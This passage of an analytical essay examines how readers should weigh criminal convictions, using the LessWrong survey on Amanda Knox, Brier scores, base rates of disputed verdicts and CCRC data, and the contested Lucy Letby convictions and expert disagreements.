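A few days after the 2009 convictions, a contributor called komponisto ran a survey on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and probability. *You Be the Jury* (komponisto, 2009) linked to two websites, one arguing that Knox and Sollecito were guilty and one arguing that they were innocent. He chose them because they were passionate and had a lot of information, and he wanted readers to face committed advocates, as jurors do. He steered readers away from news reports, which he had found contradicted one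 another.

Respondents gave a probability that each of Knox, Sollecito and Guede was guilty, and guessed how closely their opinions would match komponisto's, which he had not stated. He asked them not to read anyone else's answer before giving their own. They could read as much or as little of the evidence as they liked, and some spent only a few minutes on each site. None of them could read the trial court's explanation of its verdict, which came out the following March and was more than 400 pages long.

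The first average probability given for Knox's guilt was 0.35. *Amanda Knox*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2011), gathers the estimates that people had posted under komponisto's survey and his follow-up article. It was compiled nearly two years after that first average, just after the first acquittal. The 55 estimates of Knox's guilt have a mean of 0.27 and a median of 0.20. Eight people thought her more likely guilty than not, four said exactly 0.50, and 43 went lower. Almost everyone was confident that Guede was guilty.

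The two averages aren't directly comparable. Gwern's list includes people who answered after komponisto had published his own view, and Gwern had to infer some of the numbers from what people wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, listed at 0.15, objected that he had never given that estimate. He had written that anyone above 0.15 was paying far too much attention to other people's opinions, and he put his own figure below 0.01. Correcting his entry would change the mean by less than 0.003.

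Respondents treated the verdict very differently. One of the first to reply put the probability of Knox's guilt at 0.20 because, after learning more, he had changed his mind about one in five of the wrongful-conviction stories that had convinced him. He gave the court's verdict no weight, arguing that its controversy "screens off most of its value". Another reader asked for data on how often controversial verdicts turn out to be wrong, and pointed out that most of the people complaining knew less about the evidence than the court did.

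The second reader was right about screening off. Controversy can be a reason to trust a verdict less, but it would make the verdict worthless only if courts in controversial cases were as likely to convict innocent defendants as guilty ones. The first reader was also sensible to use his record, because it gave him a measured error rate for his own way of reading, which few people who follow trials work out.

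### The argument from the crime scene

komponisto revealed his opinion four days after the survey. In *The Amanda Knox Test* (2009) he put the probability of Knox's guilt at about 0.001, and likewise for Sollecito, and the probability of Guede's at 0.999 or more. The article's subtitle promised to show how an hour on the internet could beat a year in the courtroom.

komponisto argued that investigators should start with the evidence closest to the crime and work backwards to a suspect. A killing leaves traces on and around the victim, and evidence found further away has more possible innocent explanations. Kercher's room was full of traces of Guede, whose DNA was on and inside her body and who then fled the country. komponisto found nothing comparable for Knox or Sollecito. He dismissed the DNA evidence the prosecution relied on, which was a small amount on a bra clasp, attributed to Sollecito,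 and a tiny trace on a knife from Sollecito's kitchen, attributed to Kercher.

komponisto argued that once Guede explains the killing, Knox and Sollecito are not needed to explain it, and that suspicion could properly reach them only through Guede, for example if he had accused them early on. He had not, and it was unclear whether he and Sollecito had ever met. The prosecution's account required three people, two of whom had no history of violence, to have joined in a sexual assault and murder. komponisto thought this so unlikely in advance that only overwhelming evidence could support it.

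He treated nearly everything else as noise, including a three-second phone call and changes in Knox's account. To show how weak such evidence is, he measured it in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. He thought human intuition about suspicious behaviour could at best pick one culprit out of about a hundred people, which takes six or seven bits. A DNA profile can pick one person out of everyone alive, which takes a little over thirty.

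The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the thirty bits identify Guede but don't show whether he was alone. Finding no clear trace of Knox in the room favors her innocence only to the extent that it is more likely if she was not involved than if she was. This evidence is much weaker than thirty bits, and its strength depends on how often people take part in a violent killing without leaving detectable DNA, which komponisto did not estimate.

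His strongest point concerns the starting probability. While nobody knows who killed the victim, it is reasonable to suspect Knox much more than a stranger, because victims' housemates are sometimes the killers. But the body is evidence against a housemate only because someone must have killed the victim. Once very strong evidence points to another man, most of that suspicion should go, leaving the chance that the housemate joined him.

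komponisto soon revised his figures. He raised the estimate for Knox to "0.01 or 0.1 at most" and lowered the one for Guede to 0.99, and he admitted that he had not considered how overconfident he might be. In 2011, under Gwern's article, he added that he had followed the case for longer than most of his readers, and that 0.9 for innocence was a perfectly reasonable answer after ten minutes with the two websites. So the promise in the subtitle was misleading even on his own account, because his original confidence had taken him much more than an hour.

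### The case against komponisto

Some readers were unconvinced. A commenter called brazil84, who had put the probability of Knox's guilt at 0.90, thought it unlikely that an innocent person would have so much circumstantial evidence against her. Rolf Nelson published the longest reply, *Debunking komponisto on Amanda Knox (long)*, in February 2010. He said he believed the verdict was right, but he set out to prove only that komponisto's article was misleading.

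Nelson's best argument was that people do not leave detectable DNA everywhere they go. He wrote that investigators had found Sollecito's DNA in only two places in the house, on the bra clasp and on a cigarette butt, although Sollecito had spent time there. If so, the absence of DNA from Kercher's room was weaker evidence of innocence than komponisto had implied. Nelson also rejected komponisto's dismissal of the knife, since a sample's small size does not make it resemble a particular person's DNA. He listed evidence that komponisto had not mentioned, including footprints, phone and computer records, blood spots with mixed DNA, and signs that someone had staged a break-in.

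Critics answered that readers had already discussed these points at length under the earlier articles. One linked to news reports about how the police had handled the bra clasp. Another said that the details hardly mattered, because the prior probability was so low that the evidence would have to be far stronger to overcome it. The two sides differed mainly on this last point. The next table uses invented numbers to give the probability that a housemate took part in a killing when there is already conclusive evidence against someone else.

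| Prior probability that the housemate joined in | Other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 92% |

Someone who starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the housemate is guilty can accept much of the evidence against her from phone calls and footprints and still think her very probably innocent, while someone who starts at 1 in 10 needs only moderate evidence to think her guilty. Reading more about the footprints won't settle a disagreement about the starting probability.

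The likelihood ratios are also hard to judge from a website. Many of Nelson's items came from the prosecution, and the defence disputed its experts. Several items might also have a common cause. If the police were looking for signs that fitted their existing theory, the evidence of a staged break-in and the incriminating footprints were not independent, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would exaggerate the case.

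In 2011 two experts appointed by the appeal court in Perugia, Stefano Conti and Carla Vecchiotti, reported that the DNA results from the knife and the clasp were unreliable and that contamination was possible. The trial court had no such report. Gwern noted that the press gave the report much of the credit for the acquittal. It also supported komponisto's decision to discount both items, though it didn't show that his reasons in 2009 had been good.

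Nelson read the relevant parts of the experts' report and the court's reasons, and they did not change his mind. In a comment that appears in *All of rolf_nelson's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that, if anything, he now considered contamination of the knife even less likely. By then he and komponisto had tried a formal debate, which ended without agreement. Both had put far more work into the case than ordinary readers do, and both could read the same documents. Access to the evidence made them better informed, but they still disagreed, so readers can't count on court papers to settle the matter.

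### Scoring the estimates

The Brier score measures how accurate a probability estimate was, with lower scores being better. It is the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who put the probability of Knox's guilt at 0.20 scores 0.04 if she is innocent (0.2²) and 0.64 if she is guilty (0.8²). A person who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

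If the final acquittal counts as the truth, the 55 estimates in Gwern's list have a mean Brier score of 0.154 (lower is better). The group did clearly better than someone who gave a 0.5 probability of guilt, which would score 0.25, and much better than someone who gave 0.9 simply because a court had convicted her, which would score 0.81. The eight people who thought her probably guilty account for two-thirds of the group's total error.

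The score doesn't show whether komponisto was right to revise his estimate. An estimate of 0.001 would score 0.000001, 0.01 would score 0.0001, and 0.1 would score 0.01. All three scores are excellent, and the most reckless estimate gets the best one. An overconfident person who happens to be right scores better than a careful one, and only a long series of cases can reveal the overconfidence.

Treating the final ruling as the truth also has drawbacks. An acquittal settles only legal guilt, and the Court of Cassation's reasons were about what the evidence could prove. The score also depends on which ruling is used. The same estimates would have scored 0.154 after the acquittal of October 2011, 0.605 after the reconviction of January 2014 and 0.154 again after the final ruling in March 2015. One participant, who had estimated 0.50, commented under Gwern's article that nobody would ever know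 for sure, although he no longer had much doubt that Knox was innocent.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. A reader should expect the group's estimates to beat a steady 0.5 only if they put the probability of Knox's innocence above about 79%. The scores are therefore persuasive only to people who already believe, on other grounds, that the final court was probably right. DNA exonerations are a better test. Gwern suggested that predictions about old death-row cases, made before DNA testing, would have been a proper check on people's judgment, because the test results did not depend on another court's opinion.

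### What one case can prove

komponisto did not choose the Knox case at random. He had followed it, was sure that the court was wrong, and thought it would make a good test of other people's reasoning. He tried to hide his view by stressing the controversy and not the verdict, but some respondents guessed it. One reasoned that somebody writing about failures of rationality just after a conviction would hardly have picked a conviction he agreed with. Another found the "innocent" website much easier to follow and worried that this had biased him. The respondents were also members of one online community who shared many habits of thought, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among 55 strangers would.

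The Amanda Knox test shows that many readers could recognise a conviction that later collapsed, but even a perfect score would not show how often the same readers would reject a correct one. To find that out, someone would have to give them websites arguing for and against each of a random selection of verdicts, most of which would be right.

Suppose readers study 100 convictions, of which 90 are correct, roughly the rate Spencer's model suggests for American juries. They come to doubt 8 of the 10 wrongful convictions, but partisan websites also lead them to doubt 18 of the 90 correct ones. Only 8 of the 26 convictions they doubt are therefore wrong. If they assign a 0.20 probability of guilt to each of those 26, like the median respondent in the Knox survey, and 0.95 to the rest, their mean Brier score is 0.138 (lower is better). Someone who reads nothing and assigns 0.9 to every conviction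 scores 0.09.

The readers could still gain from their reading if they knew their own error rate. In this example, 18 of the 26 people whose convictions they doubted are guilty, so they should have put the probability of guilt at about 0.69 in those cases and about 0.97 in the others. Their score would then be 0.075, which is better than the score of someone who reads nothing. The hour of reading gave them reason to lower their confidence in a conviction, but it seldom justified rejecting the verdict.

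Strong evidence in a particular case can justify going much further, as when a DNA test excludes the convicted person and matches somebody else. In the Knox case, readers who gave great weight to the traces of Guede had a better reason for doubt than the average reader in this example. But neither they nor komponisto could tell from this one success how often their method would mislead them.

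## What a public dispute adds: the Lucy Letby convictions

People who answered the Knox survey knew that her conviction was controversial before they read any of the evidence. Many people who follow trials never learn much more than that a verdict is disputed. They see a headline about campaigners or a trailer for a documentary and have to decide whether to trust the verdict less. Whether they should depends on how easily a correct conviction attracts the same kind of dispute.

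Suppose that 4% of convictions are wrong, close to the estimate for American death sentences, and that campaigners publicly dispute 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 convictions, 400 are then wrong, and campaigners dispute 120 of them. If they also dispute 1% of the 9,600 correct convictions, that adds 96 cases, and a disputed conviction is wrong 56% of the time (120 ÷ 216). If they dispute 5% of the correct ones, that adds 480 cases, and a disputed conviction is wrong 20% of the time (120 ÷ 600).

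| Share of correct convictions that people dispute | Correct convictions in dispute | Wrong convictions in dispute | Disputed convictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 120 | 93% |
| 1% | 96 | 120 | 56% |
| 5% | 480 | 120 | 20% |
| 10% | 960 | 120 | 11% |
| 30% | 2,880 | 120 | 4% |

In the bottom row, people dispute correct and wrong convictions at the same rate, so knowing that a conviction is disputed doesn't help a reader judge whether it is correct. The absence of a dispute is not very reassuring either, because in every row 280 of the 400 wrong convictions attract no campaign. Even if campaigners dispute only 1% of correct convictions, about 3% of undisputed convictions are still wrong.

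### Why some convictions attract campaigns

Nobody has measured how often people dispute correct convictions, but publicity, money and a clean record all help a campaign start. A film about a murder that viewers remember is easier to sell than one about a burglary they never heard of. Money pays for lawyers and private experts. A nurse with no criminal record finds supporters more easily than a man with a string of convictions for violence. A clean record is some evidence of innocence, but publicity and money are not.

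Real flaws in the prosecution's evidence also attract critics, and such flaws are more common when the convicted person is innocent. A campaign that began because an outside scientist read the laboratory report and objected is therefore better evidence of a wrongful conviction than one that began with a publicist. But the evidence behind a correct conviction can also be flawed. If the laboratory bungled the petrol test in the builder's case but a camera filmed him lighting the fire, his critics would be right about the test even though he was guilty.

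Most people who say a court wrongly convicted them have no campaign supporting them. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland they can apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), the public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice after normal appeals have failed. Fewer than 7% of applicants in the year to March 2026 had a lawyer, according to the CCRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

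### What happens to the claims

The CCRC can send a case back to an appeal court if it finds a real possibility that the court would overturn the conviction or reduce the sentence. It usually needs evidence or arguments that nobody raised at the trial or on appeal. From April 1997 to September 2024, it completed 31,219 cases and referred 848 of them, or 2.7%, according to its *Facts and figures*. The courts heard 832 of the referred cases and allowed 590 of those appeals, about 71%.

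The figures for the year to March 2026 are similar. The CCRC received a record 1,841 applications and referred 45 cases. Appeal courts decided 28 referrals and allowed 22, but seven of those changed only the sentence, which has no bearing on guilt. Of the 20 appeals against conviction, 15 succeeded.

An application alone is weak evidence of a mistake. Fewer than 2% of completed cases ended in a successful appeal, although many of those cases came from people the CCRC could hardly ever have helped. In the latest year, 41% of applicants had not yet used their ordinary right of appeal. A referral is much stronger evidence, but the 71% is not the probability that a referred person is innocent. Judges overturn a conviction when they consider it unsafe, even if they think the person may well be guilty.

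The CCRC also misses some wrongful convictions. It twice declined to refer Andrew Malkinson's rape conviction, which the Court of Appeal overturned in 2023 because of new DNA evidence. It has since been re-examining old rape and murder cases in which the applicant denies being the offender. By March 2026 it had reviewed 728 of 2,553 such cases and made further inquiries in 69. Three of these have produced new forensic evidence so far, and some of it supports the original conviction.

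A referral alone does little to settle whether a conviction is unsafe, as two decisions from 2025 show. In May the Court of Appeal overturned the murder conviction of Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. In June it upheld the convictions of Colin Campbell, a nurse found guilty in 2008, under the name Colin Norris, of murdering four patients. Campbell had public supporters as well as a CCRC referral.

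### Does controversy cancel the verdict?

An early respondent to the Knox survey argued that the controversy over her conviction removed most of the verdict's value as evidence. We can use the figures in the table to test this roughly. Suppose a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty when the trial begins. If 4% of convictions are wrong, a guilty verdict raises that to 96%, a gain of 26 points.

If people dispute 10% of correct convictions, news of a dispute should lower the reader's confidence in guilt to 89%, which keeps most of the gain from the verdict. If they dispute 5%, confidence should fall to 80%, and most of the gain is lost. At about 3%, the reader should be only as confident as before the trial, and at 1%, less confident than that. The survey respondent would therefore be right if people disputed fewer than about 6% of correct convictions.

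That may be true of convictions in general, but Knox's was one of the most famous in the world, and famous convictions attract critics whether or not the court was right. If people dispute 90% of wrong famous convictions and 30% of correct ones, a dispute is only three times as likely after a wrong conviction as after a correct one. The reader's confidence in the verdict then falls only from 96% to 89%.

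Readers can often do better than this by finding out who is disputing a verdict and why. A petition from strangers and a report from specialists in the relevant field both count as disputes, but correct convictions probably attract petitions much more often than they attract such reports.

### The convictions of Lucy Letby

Lucy Letby was a nurse on the neonatal unit, the ward for sick and premature newborns, at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Deaths and sudden collapses on the unit rose sharply between June 2015 and June 2016. Two consultants who looked into them noticed that Letby had been present each time. Senior doctors went to the police in 2017, and prosecutors eventually charged her with 22 counts of murder or attempted murder involving 17 babies. She denies harming any of them.

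| Trial | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to August 2023 | Murder, 7 counts | Guilty on all 7 |
| October 2022 to August 2023 | Attempted murder, 15 counts | Guilty on 7, not guilty on 2, no verdict on 6 |
| June to July 2024 | Attempted murder, 1 of the 6 counts without a verdict | Guilty |

Letby is serving a whole-life sentence on each of the 15 counts, so she will die in prison unless a court overturns her convictions or the government intervenes.

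The Court of Appeal's *Lucy Letby v R* (2024) describes the prosecution case as circumstantial. Medical experts testified that somebody had injected air into babies' veins or stomachs, overfed one with milk, poisoned two with insulin and physically injured others. Letby was the only person present for all the incidents. She had taken home more than 200 handover sheets, searched for some of the families on Facebook, and written "I am evil, I did this" in a note that the prosecution treated as a confession. She told the jury that she often looked people up online and had taken the sheets by accident.

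The strength of her presence as evidence depends on how investigators chose the incidents. If they did so without knowing who was on duty, it is remarkable that one nurse was there every time. If her presence made a collapse more likely to look suspicious, the selection partly created the pattern.

The mixed verdicts suggest that the jurors considered the charges separately and did not accept everything the prosecution claimed. But the 15 convictions are not independent pieces of evidence. The judge told the jurors that they could convict without being sure exactly how Letby had harmed a baby, so an outsider cannot tell from the verdicts which medical explanations they believed. Similarly, nobody could tell from the verdict against Taxquet what the jury thought he had done.

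The second jury was also not independent of the first, because its members knew about Letby's earlier convictions. The judge allowed them to treat these as some support for the prosecution but told them not to convict "wholly or mainly" because of them. The prosecution's case depended mainly on a consultant who said he had found Letby standing by a premature baby's cot, doing nothing, while the baby's oxygen level was dangerously low. The Court of Appeal accepted in *R v Letby* (2024) that there were legitimate criticisms of his evidence. He had said nothing at the time or for many months afterwards, and his account was inconsistent with the records.

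Letby has twice failed to get permission to appeal. In May 2024 three judges rejected her arguments about the first trial, including a complaint about the prosecution's lead expert, the retired paediatrician Dewi Evans. They also refused to admit new evidence from Shoo Lee, a neonatologist who had co-written a 1989 paper on air in newborns' blood vessels that featured prominently at the trial. Lee's evidence was meant to show that prosecution experts had relied on skin discolouration as a sign of injected air in ways the research did not support.

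In October 2024 the court refused permission to appeal against the retrial conviction. The application concerned only whether publicity had made a fair trial impossible. The judges said it was not for them to say whether issues from the first trial remained unresolved.

### What British readers could not be told

Between the first verdicts and the retrial, British law prevented most of the public from hearing about doubts over the case. On 25 September 2023 the trial judge banned reports that would create a substantial risk of prejudicing the retrial. The ban lasted until the second jury returned its verdict on 2 July 2024. During that period the Court of Appeal heard and refused Letby's first application for permission to appeal. The BBC's *Lucy Letby denied permission for baby murders appeal* could report the refusal in May 2024 but not the judges' reasons.

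Letby's lawyers later listed 64 examples of hostile coverage from before the ban, 59 of them from the days after the first verdicts. One was a podcast in which a police officer who had interviewed Letby called her one of the worst murderers of modern times. A British reader could therefore have gone through nine months of near-silence remembering mainly those stories.

The silence was not evidence that critics had no objections, because the law would have kept even strong ones out of the papers. When the ban ended, doubts that had been building for months reached British readers all at once. Readers who concluded from this that the case had suddenly collapsed would also have been mistaken.

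The Court of Appeal held that the publicity had not made the retrial unfair, reasoning partly that jurors would have forgotten the more emotive language and remembered only the facts. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll found the reverse in their experiment on delay. The judges' better argument was that the jury was going to hear about the convictions anyway.

### The panel and the prosecution's experts

In February 2025 an international panel of 14 specialists, led by Lee, announced that it had reviewed the babies' medical records. According to a report carried by Magzter, the panel attributed the collapses to natural causes and poor medical care, and concluded, "We did not find any murders." Letby's barrister, Mark McDonald, later delivered the full findings to the CCRC. Evans has stood by his evidence, and lawyers for the families said the panel's work was "full of analytical holes".

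The two insulin charges matter especially because they supported the others. When the body makes insulin, it also releases C-peptide, so a blood test showing high insulin and low C-peptide normally suggests that someone gave the patient insulin. Peter Hindmarsh, a professor of children's hormone disorders, testified that two babies had been given insulin eight months apart. The jurors could then ask how likely it was that two different people had poisoned babies on one small unit.

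Letby accepted in court that somebody had given both babies insulin, but denied doing it. Her concession adds little evidence, because she was a nurse relying on the same laboratory results and experts as everyone else.

Critics now dispute what those results mean. Private Eye, a British magazine that has campaigned on the case, describes an April 2026 paper by Geoff Chase and Helen Shannon in a peer-reviewed diabetes journal. They summarise research from 2017 to 2023 in which premature babies who had not been given insulin had extremely high ratios of insulin to C-peptide. If that explains the two results, the prosecution loses its argument about coincidence. Chase and Shannon have been helping with Letby's application to the CCRC.

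### The inquiry and the review

The government had set up a public inquiry into the hospital under the judge Kathryn Thirlwall, who reported on 15 September 2026. CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026) quotes her finding of a "complete failure" to protect the babies. The inquiry examined how the hospital had responded and took the convictions as its starting point, although on the morning the report was published The Irish Times' *Lucy Letby report* (2026) had asked whether Thirlwall would express a view on guilt.

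The report's references to murders add no support for the verdicts. The inquiry started from the convictions, so it would have written about murders whether or not the jury was right, and its wording has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader could easily miss this, because a headline such as The Irish Times' *Some of UK nurse Lucy Letby’s murders could have been avoided* (2026) sounds like the result of a new investigation into the deaths. The report's account of the hospital's failings may be useful to both sides, since poor management could have given a murderer more time, and poor care could have caused deaths that people later blamed on a murderer.

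The CCRC's review does address whether the convictions are safe. Its *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026) dates the first application to 3 February 2025 and the main arguments to May 2025. Further expert reports were still arriving in January 2026. The CCRC asked for the defence's confidential files in February 2025 and received them that December.

In July 2026 the CCRC directed the Metropolitan Police to investigate one aspect of the original case, and the police opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are thought to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. The police have announced no findings.

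On 20 November, IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reported that Letby's lawyers had asked for an urgent review because of undisclosed information about Hindmarsh. By early December 2026 the CCRC had not announced whether it would refer the case, and all 15 convictions stood.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has also decided not to bring further charges against Letby. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes the Cheshire police as saying they thought their evidence had met the standard for a charge. Solicitor News' *CPS upholds decision not to bring further charges against Lucy Letby* reports that the CPS confirmed its decision on review and that its role is not to determine guilt or innocence. The decision is weak evidence about the existing convictions because it concerned other allegations.

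### Choosing between experts

A layperson can't tell from a description of a baby's skin whether air got into the bloodstream. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could still have good reason to trust one expert over another. He proposed looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and biases, and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each.

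**Arguments.** Goldman thought that laypeople who cannot follow a technical argument can sometimes see who is answering the other side's objections. This test is hard to apply to the Letby trial because the jury heard only the prosecution's experts. Letby's lawyers had obtained reports from their own experts but called only Letby and a plumber, who described problems with the hospital's drains and pipes. The prosecution's experts faced long cross-examination, but the judge reminded the jurors that a barrister's suggestions are not evidence.

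Since then, the panel and other defence experts have replied in detail to the prosecution's medical case, but nobody has cross-examined them. Medical findings alone also do not explain the notes and the handover sheets. Those might need little explanation if the panel is right that there were no murders, since a distressed nurse's note could not then be a confession to murder.

The length of a report is a poor substitute for judging its arguments. Private Eye notes that the prosecution's insulin reports are between 2 and 15 pages long and the new defence ones are 60 and 85, but it concedes that length does not necessarily mean quality. The new reports' references to later research are a better reason to take them seriously.

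Fourteen specialists are more convincing than one only to the extent that they reached their views separately. Suppose each has a 70% chance of finding natural causes if the causes were natural, and a 30% chance if they were not. Fourteen independent findings would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 140,000. If 13 specialists just followed their chair, the ratio would be 2.3. The value for Lee's panel must lie between these, and it also depends on whether other specialists looked at the records and disagreed.

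The number of experts supporting the prosecution has the same weakness, because their opinions were not fully independent. Sandie Bohin, a practising neonatologist, had Evans's statements when she reviewed his conclusions, and Evans advised the police on which other specialists to consult.

Both sides have relevant qualifications. The panel has more specialists in newborn medicine, and Lee helped write the research that part of the prosecution case relied on. The comparison is less clear on insulin, since Hindmarsh was a leading specialist in children's hormones, while Chase is an engineer who studies blood sugar control in intensive care.

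A court's approval of an expert is a limited credential. Bond Solon's *Expert credibility in the Letby Court of Appeal ruling* distinguishes whether a court should admit expert evidence from how much weight it deserves, which the jury decides. The Court of Appeal's *Colin Campbell v R* likewise states that the judges do not rule on the substance of a medical disagreement. The refusal of Letby's appeals therefore does not mean the judges found Evans right and Lee wrong about air in the bloodstream.

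**Interests.** Evans worked on the case for years, and being wrong would damage his reputation. Lee had already tried to give evidence for Letby before he led the panel, and he objected to the way others had used his own paper. Both men had a stake in the answer, though this doesn't show that either was dishonest. Even the CCRC has had a similar problem. The Justice Gap's *CCRC head of investigations to step down from Letby review* reports that the head of investigations had publicly praised the detective who led the investigation of Letby.

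Goldman thought an expert's track record could be the best evidence a layperson has. Someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether a predicted eclipse happened. No later event has shown whether the experts in the Letby case were right about earlier suspicious deaths, so outsiders have no success rates to compare.

Hindmarsh's professional record has drawn criticism instead. BMJ Group's *Lucy Letby* reports that his main employer was formally investigating serious concerns about him before the trial, and that this emerged only after he had given evidence. The medical regulator also imposed restrictions on him, according to Private Eye. The Justice Gap says the regulator never finished its investigation because he removed himself from the medical register. An unfinished investigation of how he treated patients doesn't show that he misread two blood tests. It matters mainly because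 the jurors might have trusted him less if they had known about it.

Goldman's tests do not settle which experts to trust here. The panel has more experts and more specialist experience with newborns. The prosecution's experts held up better under cross-examination, though the defence called no experts. Still, organised criticism from specialists is stronger evidence of a mistake than a petition is. A reader should therefore be less confident of these convictions than of an average murder conviction, but the tests do not show how much less.

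### Three public positions

Some people say the matter should be left to the courts. GB News' *Lucy Letby probe launched as CPS and police slammed* reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, took this position in Parliament, pointing to the prosecutors' independent assessment, the jury trial and the two appeal processes. The CPS stressed that two juries had convicted Letby on 15 counts.

The best argument for this view is that the courts and the CCRC have access to more of the evidence than the public does. The first jury heard ten months of evidence, and the appeal judges read a large amount of material, including trial transcripts. The CCRC can demand documents from public bodies and now has the defence's private files, which may show why Letby's lawyers called no experts. The CCRC's *Lucy Letby application received by Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2025) warns that much of the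 commentary comes from people "with only a partial view of the evidence". But this is a reason to trust the institutions that have examined the new material, and none has yet announced a conclusion about it. The two refused appeals came before the panel's report.

Others say the convictions are unsafe, without necessarily believing that Letby is innocent. Their strongest argument is based on how the charges supported one another. The prosecution used the insulin cases and her presence at every collapse to make the other cases look like part of a pattern. If the insulin evidence fails, every conviction that relied on the pattern becomes weaker. Her lawyers made a similar argument in 2024, saying that Lee's evidence made nine of the 14 original convictions unsafe and so undermined the other five.

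Supporters of this view can add that the jury heard no defence experts and didn't know about the investigation of Hindmarsh. Westminster Brief's *Lucy Letby Case* includes a debate in which one MP alleged that a doctor's emails disproved his claim to have "virtually caught" Letby. Jones warned MPs against implying wrongdoing that nobody had established. An appeal court would also ask whether the remaining evidence was enough, and it might answer differently for different babies. The retrial conviction did not depend on any expert's account of how Letby had harmed the baby.

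A third group says outsiders don't know whether she did it. Most people have read a tiny fraction of the evidence, specialists disagree about the medicine, and the usual ways of choosing between specialists give no clear answer. A reader in this position can reasonably decline to call Letby either a murderer or the victim of a miscarriage of justice.

But a reader who doesn't know whether Letby is guilty need not put the odds at fifty-fifty, and still has reason to take new information into account. If the CCRC refers the case, it will join a group in which about seven in ten appeals have succeeded. A refusal would count in favour of the convictions but, as Malkinson's case shows, would not settle the question.

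## Whether a reader should defer to a conviction, and whether that yields belief or only probability

Deferring to a court means adopting its conclusion because the court reached it. The argument for doing so is strongest in ordinary cases. Few convictions prompt a review by a panel of specialists or a referral to an appeal court, so someone who doubts an ordinary conviction usually has only a few articles and an impression to weigh against it.

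### Why courts usually deserve deference

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the general argument for deference in a 1985 article on epistemic dependence, which is reliance on other people for one's reasons to believe something. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors. No author could have done or checked all the work, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig held that a layperson can likewise have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think that other people have good reasons to believe it. He concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes less rational than relying on others.

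The jurors at the builder's trial are good candidates for this kind of trust. They heard every witness and the cross-examination, most of which the newspapers did not report. They also had to reason under rules that don't bind newspaper readers. *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?* (Ho 2025) describes several of these rules. Judges may not rely on private knowledge of the facts. American federal courts may not treat an earlier crime as proof that the defendant is the kind of person who would do it again. Under the traditional English rule on hearsay, a court may not conclude from an absent person's statement that the defendant stabbed someone, since the defence cannot cross-examine that person. Newspaper readers often draw such conclusions from earlier crimes and hearsay.

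A reader who disagrees with a conviction ought to be able to explain how the court went wrong. Perhaps a witness lied, or the jurors misunderstood a number like the 1 in 73 million in the Clark trial, or a new test has produced evidence they never had. Other people can check such an explanation, but not a feeling that the builder doesn't seem the type. Suppose 95% of convictions are correct and the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the jury's. Doubts based on such feelings would then be right more often than wrong only if the reader judged more than 95% of cases correctly.

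On the equal-weight view, people who disagree with someone as well placed as themselves should give that person's opinion as much weight as their own. *Reasonable Doubt and Disagreement* (2018) applies this view to jurors. Stein (2018) argues that nobody can rationally ignore disagreement with an equal, and that the dissent of a single appeal judge should therefore rule out a conviction. Newspaper readers have seen much less of the trial than the jurors, so they have reason to give the jury's view much more weight than their own.

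A reader can defer to a conviction because it is likely to be accurate, without valuing juries for other reasons. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Ross considers both accuracy and moral and political value in asking who should decide trials. A country could reasonably keep juries because they give ordinary people a share in justice, even if judges made slightly fewer mistakes. That would be a reason to obey the jury's verdict, but not to believe it is correct.

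### What an unexplained verdict can hide

Deference is easier to justify when the court gives its reasons. Suppose six jurors convict the builder because they trust the petrol test, but think the neighbour saw a different van. The other six trust the neighbour and think the petrol came from the generator. Stein argues that a verdict should not count as unanimous when the jurors' reasons contradict each other. A newspaper reader would not know about the contradiction from the verdict alone.

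Several legal scholars want juries to give reasons for their verdicts. Lippke (2009), in *The Case for Reasoned Criminal Trial Verdicts*, argues that defendants could then check whether the jury had respected their procedural rights, and could appeal if the reasons were defective. Curci (2019), in *Twelve Angrier Men*, proposes that American juries give reasons as Spanish juries do. Csere (2018), in *Reasoned Criminal Verdicts in the Netherlands and Spain*, looks to both countries for lessons for the United States. Published reasons would help readers too, though jurors might give the reasons that sound best instead of the ones that persuaded them.

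Because juries don't give reasons, it is also hard to tell what standard they applied. English judges tell jurors to convict only if they are sure of guilt. NLJ's *How sure is 'sure' enough?* (2026) reports a survey by Paul McKeown, Adrian Keane and Sally Stares in which 10% of respondents thought "probable" was enough to convict, while 76% thought jurors must be "absolutely certain". Only 5% correctly identified both the level of probability and the kind of doubt that matters. If jurors resemble the respondents and behave as they answer surveys, these misunderstandings are more likely to lead juries to acquit guilty people than to convict innocent ones. About nine of every twelve jurors would want certainty, and an English conviction normally needs at least ten votes, so at least seven would have to come from those nine.

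The number of dissenting jurors is sometimes public, since an English jury that convicts by a majority must say how it split. *Informative Jury Disagreement* (2026) points out that dissent is a sign that the jurors did not just follow one another, which increases the value of the votes to convict, even though a dissenting vote seems to count in the defendant's favour. Suppose each juror would vote correctly 70% of the time. If all twelve voted independently and split ten to two, their votes would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 880 for guilt. If eleven jurors copied the twelfth, a unanimous verdict would give a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. Real juries fall somewhere in between, because their members have heard the same witnesses and talked to each other.

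### Evidence the jury could not use

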